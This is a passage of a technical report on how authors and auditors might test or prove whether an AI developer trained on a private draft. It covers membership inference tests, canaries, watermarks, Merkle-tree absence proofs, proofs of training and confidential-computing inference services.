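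Training once on a document that was new to the model raised the probability of each token by about 2% on average. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85.4% of pairs, but the AUROC was only 0.767, and the test detected 3.8% of inserted documents at a false positive rate of 1%. A refined score that allowed for the noise in each document, with a separate threshold for each type of text, detected 31.4%. Short forum posts and Wikipedia pages were easier to detect. The refined test detected 12.5% of scientific papers, the type of text closest to the mathematician's draft.

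The share of accusations that are correct depends on both those rates and how rare training use is. If half of the suspected documents were in the training data, 79% of the basic test's accusations would be correct, but if only 0.2% were, fewer than 1 in 100 accusations would be correct.

Testers without a reference model do much worse. When Banaei and colleagues matched the documents for difficulty, the simple loss test had an AUROC of 0.519, and none of the tests that used only the suspect model scored above 0.57. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 methods on carefully matched texts, and the best averaged only 0.68. Curated mathematics was far easier to detect than other material, but that set included short school problems, so the finding may not carry over to a mathematician's research draft.

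### The O'Reilly books

*Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data* (Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss, 2025) reported a much higher figure for OpenAI's models on paywalled books. The study used 34 books from O'Reilly Media, which co-author Tim O'Reilly founded. Its method, DE-COP, is a multiple-choice quiz and needs no token probabilities. The model receives a real paragraph and three paraphrases of it, written in this case by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and has to pick the original. The test covered 13,962 paragraphs and put the four options in all 24 possible orders, so that any bias toward the first answer would cancel out.

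They then compared books published before each model's training cut-off with books published after it. On paywalled passages, GPT-4o had an AUROC of 82%, meaning that an older book would score higher than a newer one in about four out of five comparisons. On freely available passages, its AUROC was 64%. GPT-4o Mini had 56% on paywalled text and 55% on free text, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The earlier GPT-3.5 Turbo had 54% on paywalled text and 64% on free text.

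Rosenblat and colleagues concluded that GPT-4o had probably trained on the paywalled books. All 34 were in LibGen, a pirate library, so OpenAI could have got them there. The researchers also mentioned a more innocent possibility, that users had put excerpts into their prompts. Even when the quiz correctly detects that a model trained on a text, it does not show how the text reached the training set.

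Comparing older with newer books is the weakest part of the design. The content of software books changes quickly, and a model may do better on older ones because it knows the technology they describe. The researchers used GPT-4o Mini as a check because it has the same cut-off, and it showed almost no gap between older and newer books. But they acknowledged that a small model may remember too little for the test to work. If so, it may also be less sensitive to the age of the writing, which would make it a poor control.

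GPT-4o's general ability caused another difficulty. It picked the original 78% of the time even in books published after its training, compared with 31% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 25% for random guessing. As models get better at telling human prose from paraphrase, training has less room to improve their score. The book-level estimates also had wide confidence intervals, and the researchers called their main finding preliminary. *Copyright Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) criticised DE-COP for errors in its dataset, questionable evaluation data and heavy use of computing power.

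The study is reasonable evidence that GPT-4o treated the older books differently. It is weaker evidence that training on those books was the reason.

### Newer models that return only text

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (Hallinan, Jung and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, which are now old. The method is to give a model the opening of a text, collect many continuations, and measure how much they overlap with the real continuation. It beat DE-COP on GPT-3.5, with an AUROC of up to 0.64 against 0.55 on Wikipedia articles. GPT-4o was harder to test than its predecessors.

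More recent work has tested GPT-5-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4.5 Haiku, though these too are older than the Astra model Thom asked about. Commercial services typically restrict access to token probabilities, as *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild* (2026) notes, so the tester has to estimate them. In *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation*, Niu, Ge and Huang (2026) asked each model for the next word ten times at every position in a passage and counted how often the answer matched the real word or came close in meaning. They did this with the passage alone, then after a set of texts the model had probably trained on, and again after a set it had not. On average, the method identified 42% of the training passages while wrongly flagging 5% of the passages that were not in the training data.

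That is impressive for a test that uses only text output, but the experiment used 240 short passages from a successor to WikiMIA, a benchmark that sorts Wikipedia articles by date. Some of the apparent success may therefore come from differences between old and new articles, as with the O'Reilly books. Shi and colleagues found that mismatches between the two groups of texts could shift an AUROC by as much as 0.42, enough to make a useless test look excellent. Wikipedia articles also have many copies on the web, unlike an unpublished proof.

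The mathematician's draft has about 6,000 words. Ten requests for each word under each of three conditions would total 180,000, and many of them would send a large part of the draft back to the company she suspects. She would need an account with training switched off, or the test could put her text into a later model. She can also test only models that the developer lets her use. OpenAI found its Navier–Stokes proof with an internal model, so Buckmaster and Alpöge could not run any of these tests on that model without OpenAI's help.

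### Why outsiders cannot measure the false positive rate

A tester with full access to token probabilities still has to convince a judge that the test rarely gives a positive result for developers who didn't train on the text. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that nobody outside the company can do this for an ordinary text and a commercial model.

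They treat the accusation as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the developer trained the model f on its dataset without the text x. If the tester accuses the developer whenever a score T(f, x) falls in some range S, the false positive rate is

FPR = Pr[T(f, x) ∈ S], where f comes from training without x

To measure the test's false positive rate, the tester would have to train the model repeatedly without the draft and count how often the test still flagged the draft. An outsider does not have the developer's dataset or training method, and could not afford the computing.

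Testers usually try the test on their one model with other texts that were certainly not in its training data. Zhang and colleagues give a simple example of how this can mislead. Suppose that half of all training runs without x produce a model with a low loss on x, while the loss on every other unseen text is always high. The tester tries the other texts, finds no false positives and reports a false positive rate of 0%, although the true rate for x is 50%.

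A more practical difficulty is finding unseen texts comparable with x. Articles published after the training cut-off differ because they mention new events. Articles from just before and just after the cut-off are more alike, but the developer may have collected that kind of text a year earlier, so even the "before" articles may not have been in the training set. The official cut-off may also be inexact.

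An author could instead use her own unpublished drafts for comparison, but a finished version usually reads differently from an early one, and publication changes the rest of the web. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling had chosen her hero's name at random from a list that also contained "Leo Osborne". A model that had never trained on the books would still give "Harry Potter" a higher probability because so many reviews and fan pages use that name. This problem is smaller for a draft that is still private. But if the mathematician has given talks about lemma 4, her phrases may have entered the training data through other people's notes.

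Banaei and colleagues measured a real statistical signal under controlled conditions, but the argument implies that an outsider cannot put a reliable error rate on a single accusation. Recent statistical work has not solved this problem. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (Niu, Ge and Huang, 2026) proves that its method keeps false accusations below a chosen limit, but the proof assumes a set of documents that are known to be unused and are interchangeable with the suspect ones. The method also requires some documents already known to have been used or not used in training, and the paper suggests that the developer might help to identify them.

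### Many documents instead of one

Dataset inference tests a whole collection, so that weak signals from many documents can add up. As *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) describes it, the tester computes several scores for each suspect document and each comparison document, learns how best to combine them, and then runs a standard statistical test on documents that were set aside, to check whether the suspect group looks more like training data than the comparison group does.

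The gain can be large. In the experiment by Banaei and colleagues, a tester using the near-perfect reference model needed 13 matched pairs for an 80% chance of detecting training, at a 5% false positive rate. With the public checkpoint from the start of the training stage as the reference, the tester needed 87 pairs.

Testing a larger collection of texts does not correct a bad comparison, and may make the error look more certain. Banaei and colleagues found that scientific papers they had never inserted into the training data also became more probable, because the model had trained on so many similar papers. This indirect gain was larger than the extra gain from inserting a paper. When they compared 13 papers from outside the training data with unused forum posts, the test wrongly indicated more than 99.9% of the time that the model had trained on the papers.

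A user could build a fair comparison into her own work by writing short notes in pairs, tossing a coin to choose which note in each pair to enter into the chatbot, and keeping the other private. If the developer has not trained on any of the notes, the coin tosses are unrelated to the model, so each entered note has an even chance of scoring better than its partner. All ten entered notes in ten pairs would score better by chance only once in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times. The test therefore has a known false positive rate, but without a good reference model it would probably miss most real training use.

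### One string in a thousand

A canary test uses the same method with a single random draw. Suppose the mathematician lists 1,000 random strings of the same length and format. She picks one at random, puts it in her draft, and leaves the list and a record of the draw with a notary. When a new model appears, she puts each string in turn into the same sentence of the draft, measures the model's loss on the string, and ranks the strings from lowest loss to highest. If the model never trained on her string, directly or through a copy, the ranking cannot depend on her draw, so her string has a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing in any given place, including first.

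More generally, if she counts a place among the first k of N strings as a positive result, Zhang and colleagues show that

FPR ≤ k/N

She doesn't need to know anything about the training data, because the test relies only on her own randomness. But she has to keep the planted string out of public documents and treat all 1,000 strings alike. If she repeatedly tests only the planted string through an account with training switched on, she may add it to the next model's training data herself.

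Even a correct positive result shows only that the string reached the training data, possibly through her co-author's account. It would not show that lemma 4 helped the model prove anything.

A filter for personal information may mistake a random string for a password or an account number and delete it, and a model that turns the draft into exercises will probably leave the string out. She could instead randomly choose one of 1,000 harmless versions of a worked example, each with different numbers. The example would look natural and be more likely to survive, but a model might learn it less distinctly.

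Text watermarks spread the random choice over a whole document. Software uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, then nudges the wording towards the green ones. A model that trains on enough of this text will tend to favour the same words. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) reports a marking method that detected training in 73.4% of cases at a false positive rate of 1%, with a model of 7 billion parameters and an injection rate of 10%. At those rates, a positive result multiplies the odds that the model trained on the text by about 73, which the paper presents as strong evidence for a court. But it would raise prior odds of 1 in 1,000 to only about 1 in 14.

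Verbatim reproduction can be stronger evidence than any of these scores. If a short prompt makes the model produce fifty unusual words from an unpublished draft, coincidence is very unlikely. But a model can usually learn from a text without memorising it that well, so most training use would leave no such evidence.

### Ten thousand users with canaries

A false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 is convincing for one user who planned one test. If 10,000 users each plant a canary and the developer trains on none of them, the expected number of false alarms is 10,000 × 0.001 = 10. The chance of at least one is

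1 − 0.999¹⁰,⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.995%

Ten people could then truthfully announce that a model had ranked their secret string first out of 1,000. The other 9,990 would have nothing to post, so the public would hear only from the ten.

Now suppose that 20 of the 10,000 canaries did enter training and the test catches half of them. The test would raise ten correct alarms and about ten false ones, and nobody could tell from the ranking alone which were which. A user who tests many drafts on many models has the same problem unless she accounts for every test she ran.

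To reduce false alarms, each user could plant two strings, drawn independently from two lists of 1,000, and count the test as positive only if the model ranks both first in their lists. The probability of this happening by chance is one in a million, so 10,000 users would produce an expected 0.01 false alarms in total, and each would have to score only 2,000 strings. The disadvantage is that the test will miss more real cases, because the model must have learned both strings well enough to rank them first.

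Repetition makes it easier to detect that a model was trained on a text. For scientific papers, Banaei and colleagues found that the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate rose from 6% after one copy to 14% after two, 41% after four and 79% after eight, although they had only about 100 pairs at each level. A mathematician who puts the same canary in eight versions of her draft may have a much better chance of detecting training, unless deduplication removes most of the copies.

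### When the test finds nothing

Developers might like to use a negative result as evidence of innocence. For a text that entered training once, it is worth very little. At a false positive rate of 1%, the basic test of Banaei and colleagues caught 5.5% of single-copy scientific papers when it had its own threshold for them. It therefore failed to flag 94.5% of the papers that were in the training data and 99% of those that were not. If the mathematician thought the chance of training was 50% before the test, a negative result should lower it only to

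0.945 / (0.945 + 0.99) ≈ 48.8%

With eight copies and the 79% detection rate, the same calculation gives about 17.5%. That is useful, but far from an acquittal.

These figures assume an excellent reference model, and most testers have a poor one or none. The signal also weakens as training continues. Documents added near the start of the training stage had lost at least 79% of their peak effect by the end of it. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning removed much less, and 89% of the average effect remained after OLMo's full post-training.

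A developer could give a negative result more weight by deliberately inserting canaries into its training data, at the repetition rate expected of real users' text, and showing that an independent tester could find them. If the tester found 95 of 100 deliberately inserted canaries and none of 100 canaries from opted-out accounts, the second result would be evidence that the model was not trained on text from those accounts.

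### Wording and ideas

All these tests start from a particular sequence of words. Most of the methods that Shi and colleagues tested look for exact wording, not meaning. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) points out that a lightly edited text may keep its sensitive content but no longer match the training string. Even a change of file format matters. When Banaei and colleagues trained on the LaTeX source of some papers and then scored the text of the same papers from their PDFs, only about 35% of the effect remained, though every theorem was the same. A test of lemma 4's original wording could therefore miss exercises based on it.

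A test can also make the opposite error, because a model may give the mathematician's draft a low loss after training on someone else's similar paper. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) showed that tests often flag examples that closely resemble training examples but were not used in training. In the paper's hypothetical case, an auditor takes such a result to court, and the accused company runs the same test on similar examples it never used and gets the same result. OpenAI could offer a similar defence over Buckmaster and Alpöge's drafts, since Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had already published papers on the same approach.

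A tester could look for the idea itself by checking whether the model uses the trick on a new inequality, but a model that does could have learned the trick from the draft or from a textbook.

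## Cryptographic proof of what a model was trained on

Tests on a finished model can at best give the mathematician a probability that her draft was used. The developer has the training files and could use cryptography to prove facts about them without showing them to her. It would have to prove that her draft is absent from a particular collection of files, and that it trained the model on that collection and nothing else. Standard tools are enough to prove that the draft is absent, but proving what the model was trained on is far harder, and nobody is known to have done it for a complete model of the size that OpenAI or Anthropic sells.

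### Hashes and Merkle trees

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, usually 256 bits long. The same file always gives the same hash, an extra comma gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. Publishing a dataset's hash therefore makes a cryptographic commitment, a short value that fixes the dataset's contents without revealing them. If the developer later swaps a file, the dataset will no longer match the published hash.

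With one hash for the whole dataset, the developer would have to hand over everything to prove anything about one document. A Merkle tree avoids this. The developer hashes each document, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single hash, the root, remains. With four documents:

root = H( H(h₁, h₂), H(h₃, h₄) )

To prove that document 3 is in the tree, the developer supplies h₄ and H(h₁, h₂). The verifier hashes document 3, combines the hash with those two values and compares the result with the published root. Each doubling of the dataset adds one hash to the proof, so proving that a document is in a dataset of 2³⁰ (about a billion) documents takes only 30 hashes, or 960 bytes.

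To prove that a document is absent, the developer sorts the document hashes before building the tree. Suppose the hash of the mathematician's draft begins 7c41a2e0. The developer shows her the entries at positions 521,170,004 and 521,170,005, which begin 7c41a2df and 7c41a2e3, with an inclusion proof for each. An entry's path through the tree fixes its position, so she can tell that the two are neighbours. Her hash would have to lie between them, so it is not in the tree.

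This works only if the list is sorted, since otherwise the developer could have put her hash somewhere else. An auditor can check the order without seeing any documents. The hashes of a billion documents take up about 34 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop.

Anyone who holds that list can also test whether a text they already have is in it, which the developer may not want. *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training* (Sharma, 2026), a master's thesis at TU Delft, uses a more private commitment that can prove whether a record is present or absent and reveal nothing else. In the thesis, a bank commits to its customer records, and an auditor learns which of a company's training records are among them without seeing any of the data. A mathematician could commit to her draft in the same way. Each check took 4.5 milliseconds and produced 20 kilobytes of proof. Checking a billion documents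 would take eight weeks on one machine and produce about 21 terabytes of proof, which is a lot but not unreasonable.

Sharma tested the protocol only on linear and logistic regression, which are far simpler than language models. The protocol also does not prevent the company from committing to one dataset for the proof of training and a different one for the comparison with the bank's records.

### From the dataset to the model

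A developer could commit to a dataset that contains no confidential material and then train on a different one. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a protocol for proving that a model was trained on the stated dataset, which it calls "Proof-of-Training-Data". The developer gives a verifier its data, code, settings and checkpoints, and the verifier tests whether they are consistent with each other. The developer therefore has to trust the verifier to keep this material secret.

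The protocol starts before training, when the developer computes a number called the seed from the hashes of all its documents:

s = H( H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r )

Here ∘ joins strings, and r is a 32-bit number that the developer picks so that it can run several experiments on the same data. The seed determines the model's random starting parameters and the order in which it trains on the documents. If the developer later deletes lemma 4 from the declared dataset, the seed changes, and the declared order no longer resembles the order the model followed.

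During training, the developer saves checkpoints at regular intervals. In their main experiments, Choi and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 for 18,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. This divided the run into 18 segments, each with its own documents.

The verifier then looks for traces of each document at the right point in the run. For a document d and a checkpoint W, let

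M(d, W) = average loss on held-out documents − loss on d

Models briefly overfit to what they have just trained on, so M is usually highest at the checkpoint right after the segment containing d, and then fades. The verifier can check this pattern using 1% of the documents. This check exposes invented checkpoints and "glued" ones. In gluing, a developer presents the start of one run and the end of another to hide what the second model learned early on. The verifier can detect this because the model's traces of all the earlier segments vanish at the join.

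To test whether the developer skipped any of the documents it declared for a segment, the verifier measures how much M rises during that segment for the declared documents and for held-out ones. Suppose the rise is below some low threshold for 10% of the held-out documents. If the developer skipped half of the declared documents, that half should behave like held-out text, so at least 5% of all the declared documents should fall below the threshold. If only 1% do, the developer skipped at most about a tenth of them.

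Added data is harder to catch, because the verifier cannot test documents it does not know about. It can look for segments of training in which the parameters moved unusually far, retrain those segments on the declared data, and compare the result with the saved checkpoint. The hardware introduces small random differences, so the verifier has to allow some tolerance. In the experiments, retraining revealed when a developer had added 50% more text of the same kind to one segment, or 5% more data in the form of computer code.

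Choi and colleagues estimate that the new tests use 1.3% of the original training compute, not counting the re-runs. They warn that the protocol misses modest additions in a few segments, so it cannot yet detect copyright violations. The mathematician's draft would be even harder to detect. Each segment in the experiments contained about 490 million tokens, while her draft has about 8,000, some 3,000 times fewer than the 5% addition. The protocol also does not apply to reinforcement learning, where the developer does not know the data in advance.

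### Proof-of-learning and its weaknesses

The saved checkpoints and re-run segments come from an older idea called proof-of-learning, which lets a developer show that it trained a model itself rather than stealing it. Its designers assumed that a cheat would use less computing power than honest training requires. That is reasonable for a thief, but a developer that wants to hide part of its data has already completed the whole training run and can use more computing power to create a false record.

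Researchers soon found ways to forge such records. A dishonest developer can choose "random" starting parameters that are already close to the finished model, or push the parameters in a chosen direction by inventing training examples or reordering ordinary ones. Choi and colleagues block these attacks by making the developer commit to the data before learning the seed, which determines the starting parameters and the order of the examples. But they describe their defences as heuristic, and expect others to find new attacks.

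In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) record every training step instead of every thousandth. Their software adds a hash of the data and a compact fingerprint of the parameters to a signed chain, then replays a random 1% of the steps. It handled a model with 2.02 billion parameters, using at most 19% more time and 11% more memory. A verifier can ask whether a given text was in the recorded data.

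If a developer trained on the draft in one step and recorded something else, replay alone would detect the substitution about 1% of the time. With eight copies in eight different steps, the chance of detection would be 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 8%. It would pass 95% only at around 300 altered steps. The developer could replay more steps, but this would take more computation. The fast version of the system runs its checking program on the developer's machines, and Liu and Sharma assume that the developer cannot forge that program's behaviour.

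### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A developer can use a zero-knowledge proof to convince anyone that it carried out a stated computation on committed data. The proof does not reveal the data or the parameters, so the developer does not have to trust the verifier.

Most of the work in a training step is matrix multiplication, and each entry in the result is a long sum. The sumcheck protocol lets a verifier check a sum of 2³⁰ terms without adding them up again. The verifier sends the developer 30 random numbers, one at a time, and each answer halves the number of terms left to check. At the end, the verifier checks a single value against the commitment. A developer that started with a false total passes only if one of the random numbers happens to cancel out the error. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the chance of this is at most the number of rounds times the degree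 of the polynomials involved, divided by the size of the number system, about 2²⁵⁴. For 30 rounds and degree 2, the chance is less than 1 in 2²⁴⁸.

The verifier can usually check a proof in a few seconds at most, but producing one is very slow because the developer has to convert the model's arithmetic into whole numbers and commit to all the intermediate values. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) report in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that proving one adapter step for a model with 7 billion parameters takes 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, although the software can process the model one layer at a time.

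Proofs of training updates have reached models with 13 billion parameters, but Liao and colleagues proved only the training of a LoRA adapter, a small add-on to a fixed model. Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) also prove adapter training in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, but they do not report the model's size, so their faster times are hard to judge. Proofs of training that updates all the parameters cover much smaller models. Li and Fan (2025), in *SUMMER*, reached 12 million parameters with a recurrent network, an older design than the one behind today's chatbots.

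*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of the computation by proving a finished checkpoint's loss on a chosen text instead of proving how the checkpoint was trained. The developer commits to the checkpoint, an auditor chooses the text, and the developer then proves the loss. This could help Buckmaster and Alpöge, who cannot query the internal model that OpenAI used. But they would have to give OpenAI the text, and the proven loss would only be the starting point for a membership test, which would still have all the usual weaknesses of such tests.

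*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) sets out a design for verifying full pre-training. The developer would commit to its data and intermediate results during training, a separate device would record the traffic between the developer's computers, and an auditor would demand proofs for randomly chosen training steps.

| System | What the developer proves | Largest model | Reported cost |
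|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Fan | Updates to all parameters | 12 million parameters | 70.1 seconds per step |
| Liao and colleagues | Updates to an adapter | 13 billion | 122–249 seconds per step, plus 156–554 for commitments |
| Akgül and colleagues | Updates to an adapter, with rules on data sources | Not reported | 16.8–31.2 seconds per step |
| Liang and colleagues | A finished checkpoint's loss on chosen text | 13 billion | 131 seconds for the main operations on 512 tokens |
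| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | Sampled steps of full pre-training | 405 billion, on paper only | 2–10% of training cost, estimated |

Xia and colleagues estimate that proving an adapter step takes about 1,000 times as much computation as the step itself. At the slowest rates in the table, a fine-tuning run of 10,000 single-example steps would take one processor about 93 days to prove. A bank might pay for that, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate that existing methods would multiply the cost of pre-training by about 500,000, which would turn a $100 million run into a $50 trillion one.

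Their own design is supposed to remove nearly all of that, but it has 13 open problems, and they expect a usable prototype to take about three years. It does not yet cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their parameters for each token. An auditor who checks only a sample of training steps could also miss a draft that was used once.

As Sharma points out, a proof of training ties the model to the committed dataset but does not limit what that dataset contains. Even a perfect proof therefore does not show that the draft was absent. The developer also has to prove, using the same commitment, that the dataset does not contain the draft.

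### Attested training and signed lineage

A developer could get much of the benefit at far lower cost by training inside a trusted execution environment, the isolated processor mode that an auditor might use to search training files. The training program would hash every file it loaded, build the Merkle tree and save the finished model. The hardware would then sign a report containing the hashes of the program, the data and the model. Fewer people could tamper with this record than with an ordinary log, because the developer's administrators could not alter the computation while it ran.

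Outsiders would have to trust the chip maker, whose keys sign the report, and the hardware's isolation, which attackers sometimes break. Somebody also has to read the training program to check that it hashes every file, because the report only identifies the program. Older secure hardware protects only the central processor, which is too slow to train a large model. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) therefore describes a system in which the secure processor keeps the model, sends the heavy calculations to an ordinary graphics processor, and recomputes a random selection of the results. Newer equipment can include the graphics processors in the protected area. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), it encrypts the links between the chips, and a remote user can check the whole setup through attestation.

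The hardware cannot verify where a file came from. If an earlier program had copied lemma 4 from a chat into a folder called "licensed textbooks", the report would accurately include the hash of a file in that folder. Akgül and colleagues likewise warn that secure hardware alone cannot establish which data a developer used.

Signed lineage records address the earlier steps. Each program that handles the data signs a short statement of what it received and what it produced, as in this invented example:

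> 3 June, 02:14. Program: opt-out filter, version 41 (hash 9e07…). Input: chat export of 2 June (root 51bc…). Output: 2,114,006 conversations (root d83a…).

An investigator can follow root d83a to the next program's record and continue through the records to the training run. The signatures add almost no overhead, and if an outside body stores a dated copy, the developer cannot change the history undetected. But a signature shows only who made a statement. The developer holds the keys and could sign a false record or leave out a program. Keeping the keys inside attested hardware makes false records harder to produce, but it does not make omissions harder.

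Akgül and colleagues build such records into the proof of training. Their system commits to each document's source and licence and enforces a quota for each source, which could be zero for consumer chats. It still depends on documents being labelled honestly. *ZKPROV* (2025) ties a model's answers to datasets that an authority has approved, without proving the training computation. A hospital could use this to check that its model has an approved source, but it does not rule out extra training on other data.

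### What a valid proof can miss

An absence proof covers only one exact file. If the mathematician pasted her draft without its title page, or the developer's software changed the line breaks, the hash in the tree would differ from hers and the developer could truthfully prove her version absent. Developers can reduce this problem by hashing short overlapping passages instead of whole documents. A draft of 6,000 words contains 5,961 passages of 40 words, and a match on any of them would be informative. Banaei and colleagues ran a search of this kind on about 9 terabytes of open training data to check that their test documents were new to the model, and had to replace 156 of them. They note that shorter or heavily paraphrased overlaps may remain.

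A model can sometimes produce a passage that was not in its training data. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) reports that a model trained on related text completed six chosen texts word for word, although none of them counted as part of its training data under the usual matching rule.

Synthetic data can cause a similar failure, whether or not the developer intends it. If a model wrote fifty exercises from lemma 4 of the draft, the tree would contain the exercises but not the draft, and every proof would still be valid. To rule this out, the developer would have to record the prompt and the model behind each synthetic document. That model may also have learned from private text, so it would need its own proof of training, as would any model that wrote its training data.

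A proof is also limited to the training between its starting and final checkpoints. A developer could fine-tune a model on users' chats, call the result the starting checkpoint and prove everything after that. Choi and colleagues' seed prevents this when training starts from random parameters, but proofs of adapter training start from an existing model. After the proven run, the developer could train the model further and sell the new version under the old name. Anyone can check a downloadable model's parameters against the committed hash, but customers who can use a model only through an API can't, and Training Witnesses certifies nothing for them. They would need attestation of the software that answers their prompts.

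An inspector would have to watch the computers themselves to find hidden runs. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that hashes all data entering and leaving a data centre, and MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* combines network taps with re-running random samples. Both are meant to check AI agreements between parties that distrust each other, and would be a heavy burden in a dispute over one proof. The fingerprinting proposal also does not cover computers the developer has not declared.

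OpenAI moved its agents to a further-trained model partway through the Navier–Stokes project, so a proof about the earlier model would not cover the later one. OpenAI would need proofs for both models, and for any other model whose output helped train them. None of these proofs would rule out direct access to the confidential prompts or unpublished drafts.

It may also be too late for a full proof in the 2026 disputes. OpenAI could publish a Merkle root for its training data now, but that would only prevent later changes. If it kept its checkpoints, data order and random seeds, a verifier could re-run parts of the training. This would be better evidence than a one-line denial, but it would lack the protection of a seed computed from the data before training began.

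### Adoption by developers

No frontier developer is known to have adopted any of these schemes to prove what its models trained on. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that there was no technical way to check a developer's claims about a training run, so regulators had to rely on developers' own reports. Liu and Sharma consider their system ready for academic laboratories and for models with public parameters, and they have opened a public leaderboard for certified runs.

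Lawfare describes a related demonstration by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the non-profit OpenMined, in which the parties could inspect each other's code before relying on it.

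## Systems built so that the developer cannot read the prompt

If a developer never holds a readable copy of a draft, its staff cannot read the draft or train a model on it. Apple, Google and Meta have built some AI features of their phones and apps this way. The user's device encrypts the prompt so that only software inside a trusted execution environment can decrypt it. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose products Buckmaster and Alpöge used, are not known to offer this protection for ChatGPT, Codex or Claude.

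Messaging apps with end-to-end encryption carry messages that the company never decrypts. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains that a chatbot cannot do the same, because the model needs readable text. Newer systems instead keep the text encrypted until it reaches a sealed part of the server, which the company's own administrators are not supposed to be able to access.

### One request, step by step

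Suppose the mathematician sends lemma 4 to such a service. When the server starts, its processor computes a hash of the software being loaded, called the measurement. The protected environment also creates a pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt text with the public key, but only the private key can decrypt it, and the private key never leaves the environment.

The server then produces a signed attestation report, like this invented one:

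> Processor: genuine. Software measurement: a41f… Public key: 77d0… Random number received from the user: 5e18…

Her device uses the chip maker's certificate to check the signature. It checks that 5e18 is the number it just sent, since otherwise somebody could be replaying an old report. Then it looks for a41f in a public list of approved software. If any check fails, the device sends nothing.

If all the checks succeed, the device picks a random key k and sends two pieces of data:

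c₁ = Enc(public key, k) and c₂ = Enc(k, lemma 4)

The environment uses its private key to recover k from c₁, then uses k to recover the lemma from c₂. The model writes its answer, the software encrypts the answer with k, and the server deletes the text. The machines that route the traffic handle only c₁ and c₂. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) describes much the same steps, and an outside organisation keeps the list of approved software.

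Apple also hides who sent each request. A relay run by another company conceals the device's internet address, and a single-use credential shows that the request is valid without identifying the user. Each device encrypts its request so that only a few of the servers can read it, which prevents an attacker who breaks into one server from directing a particular person's requests to it.

That protects a heavy user less well than a light one. Suppose an intruder controls one server in a thousand, and five servers can read each request. Only 0.5% of requests are exposed. But a service that keeps nothing between requests must receive the whole conversation, including the draft, with each one. If the mathematician asks 200 questions, the chance that the intruder can read at least one request is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. The intruder would not have her name, though a specialist might recognise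 the mathematics.

### What the public log shows

The list of approved software is a transparency log, usually a Merkle tree that the operator can add to but not edit, because removing an old entry would change the root that other people have saved. The mathematician's device refuses any program missing from the log, so the developer cannot show inspectors one program and secretly run another for her.

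The log only identifies a program. Someone still has to examine the program to check that it doesn't, for example, copy every prompt into a training folder. Apple promises to publish every production version in binary form, the form that machines run, within 90 days of logging it. A bad version could run for almost three months before outsiders could inspect it, but Apple could not later deny having approved it.

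Apple publishes source code only for selected parts of Private Cloud Compute. It also provides a virtual research environment that lets researchers run the server software on a Mac (MacRumors, *Apple Shares Private Cloud Compute Virtual Research Environment, Provides Bounties for Vulnerabilities*, 2024). flyingpenguin's *Apple WWDC Announces Privacy Leap Off a Cliff* objects that outsiders cannot rebuild the programs from source and confirm that they get the same result. The criticism is fair, because researchers have to analyse binaries instead, which is slow. They can at least compare those binaries with the log.

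The user also has to trust the software that makes the checks, and Apple writes the iPhone software as well as the server software. A chatbot in a web browser would give even less assurance, because the developer's server sends the checking code every time the page loads and could send one user a different version.

### Systems in use in late 2026

Apple originally ran Private Cloud Compute only on its own chips. In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that some features would run in Google's data centres, on Intel processors and NVIDIA graphics processors. These features use Apple models built with the technology behind Google's Gemini. Stan (2026), in *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC*, reported that the new Siri was one of these features.

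Apple still decides which software its devices will accept, and it worked with Google on open-source software for the host machines, according to Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*. Apple said in June that the Google machines would gain the full set of protections gradually over a summer preview. In July, it added a notice for features that use Google's servers, as Christoffel (2026) reported in *Apple adds new popup for AI features that send data to Google*. Apple (2026) has published Ernst & Young's audit report on how Apple puts these servers into service, but the period it covers ends on 30 April 2026, before Apple announced the expansion.

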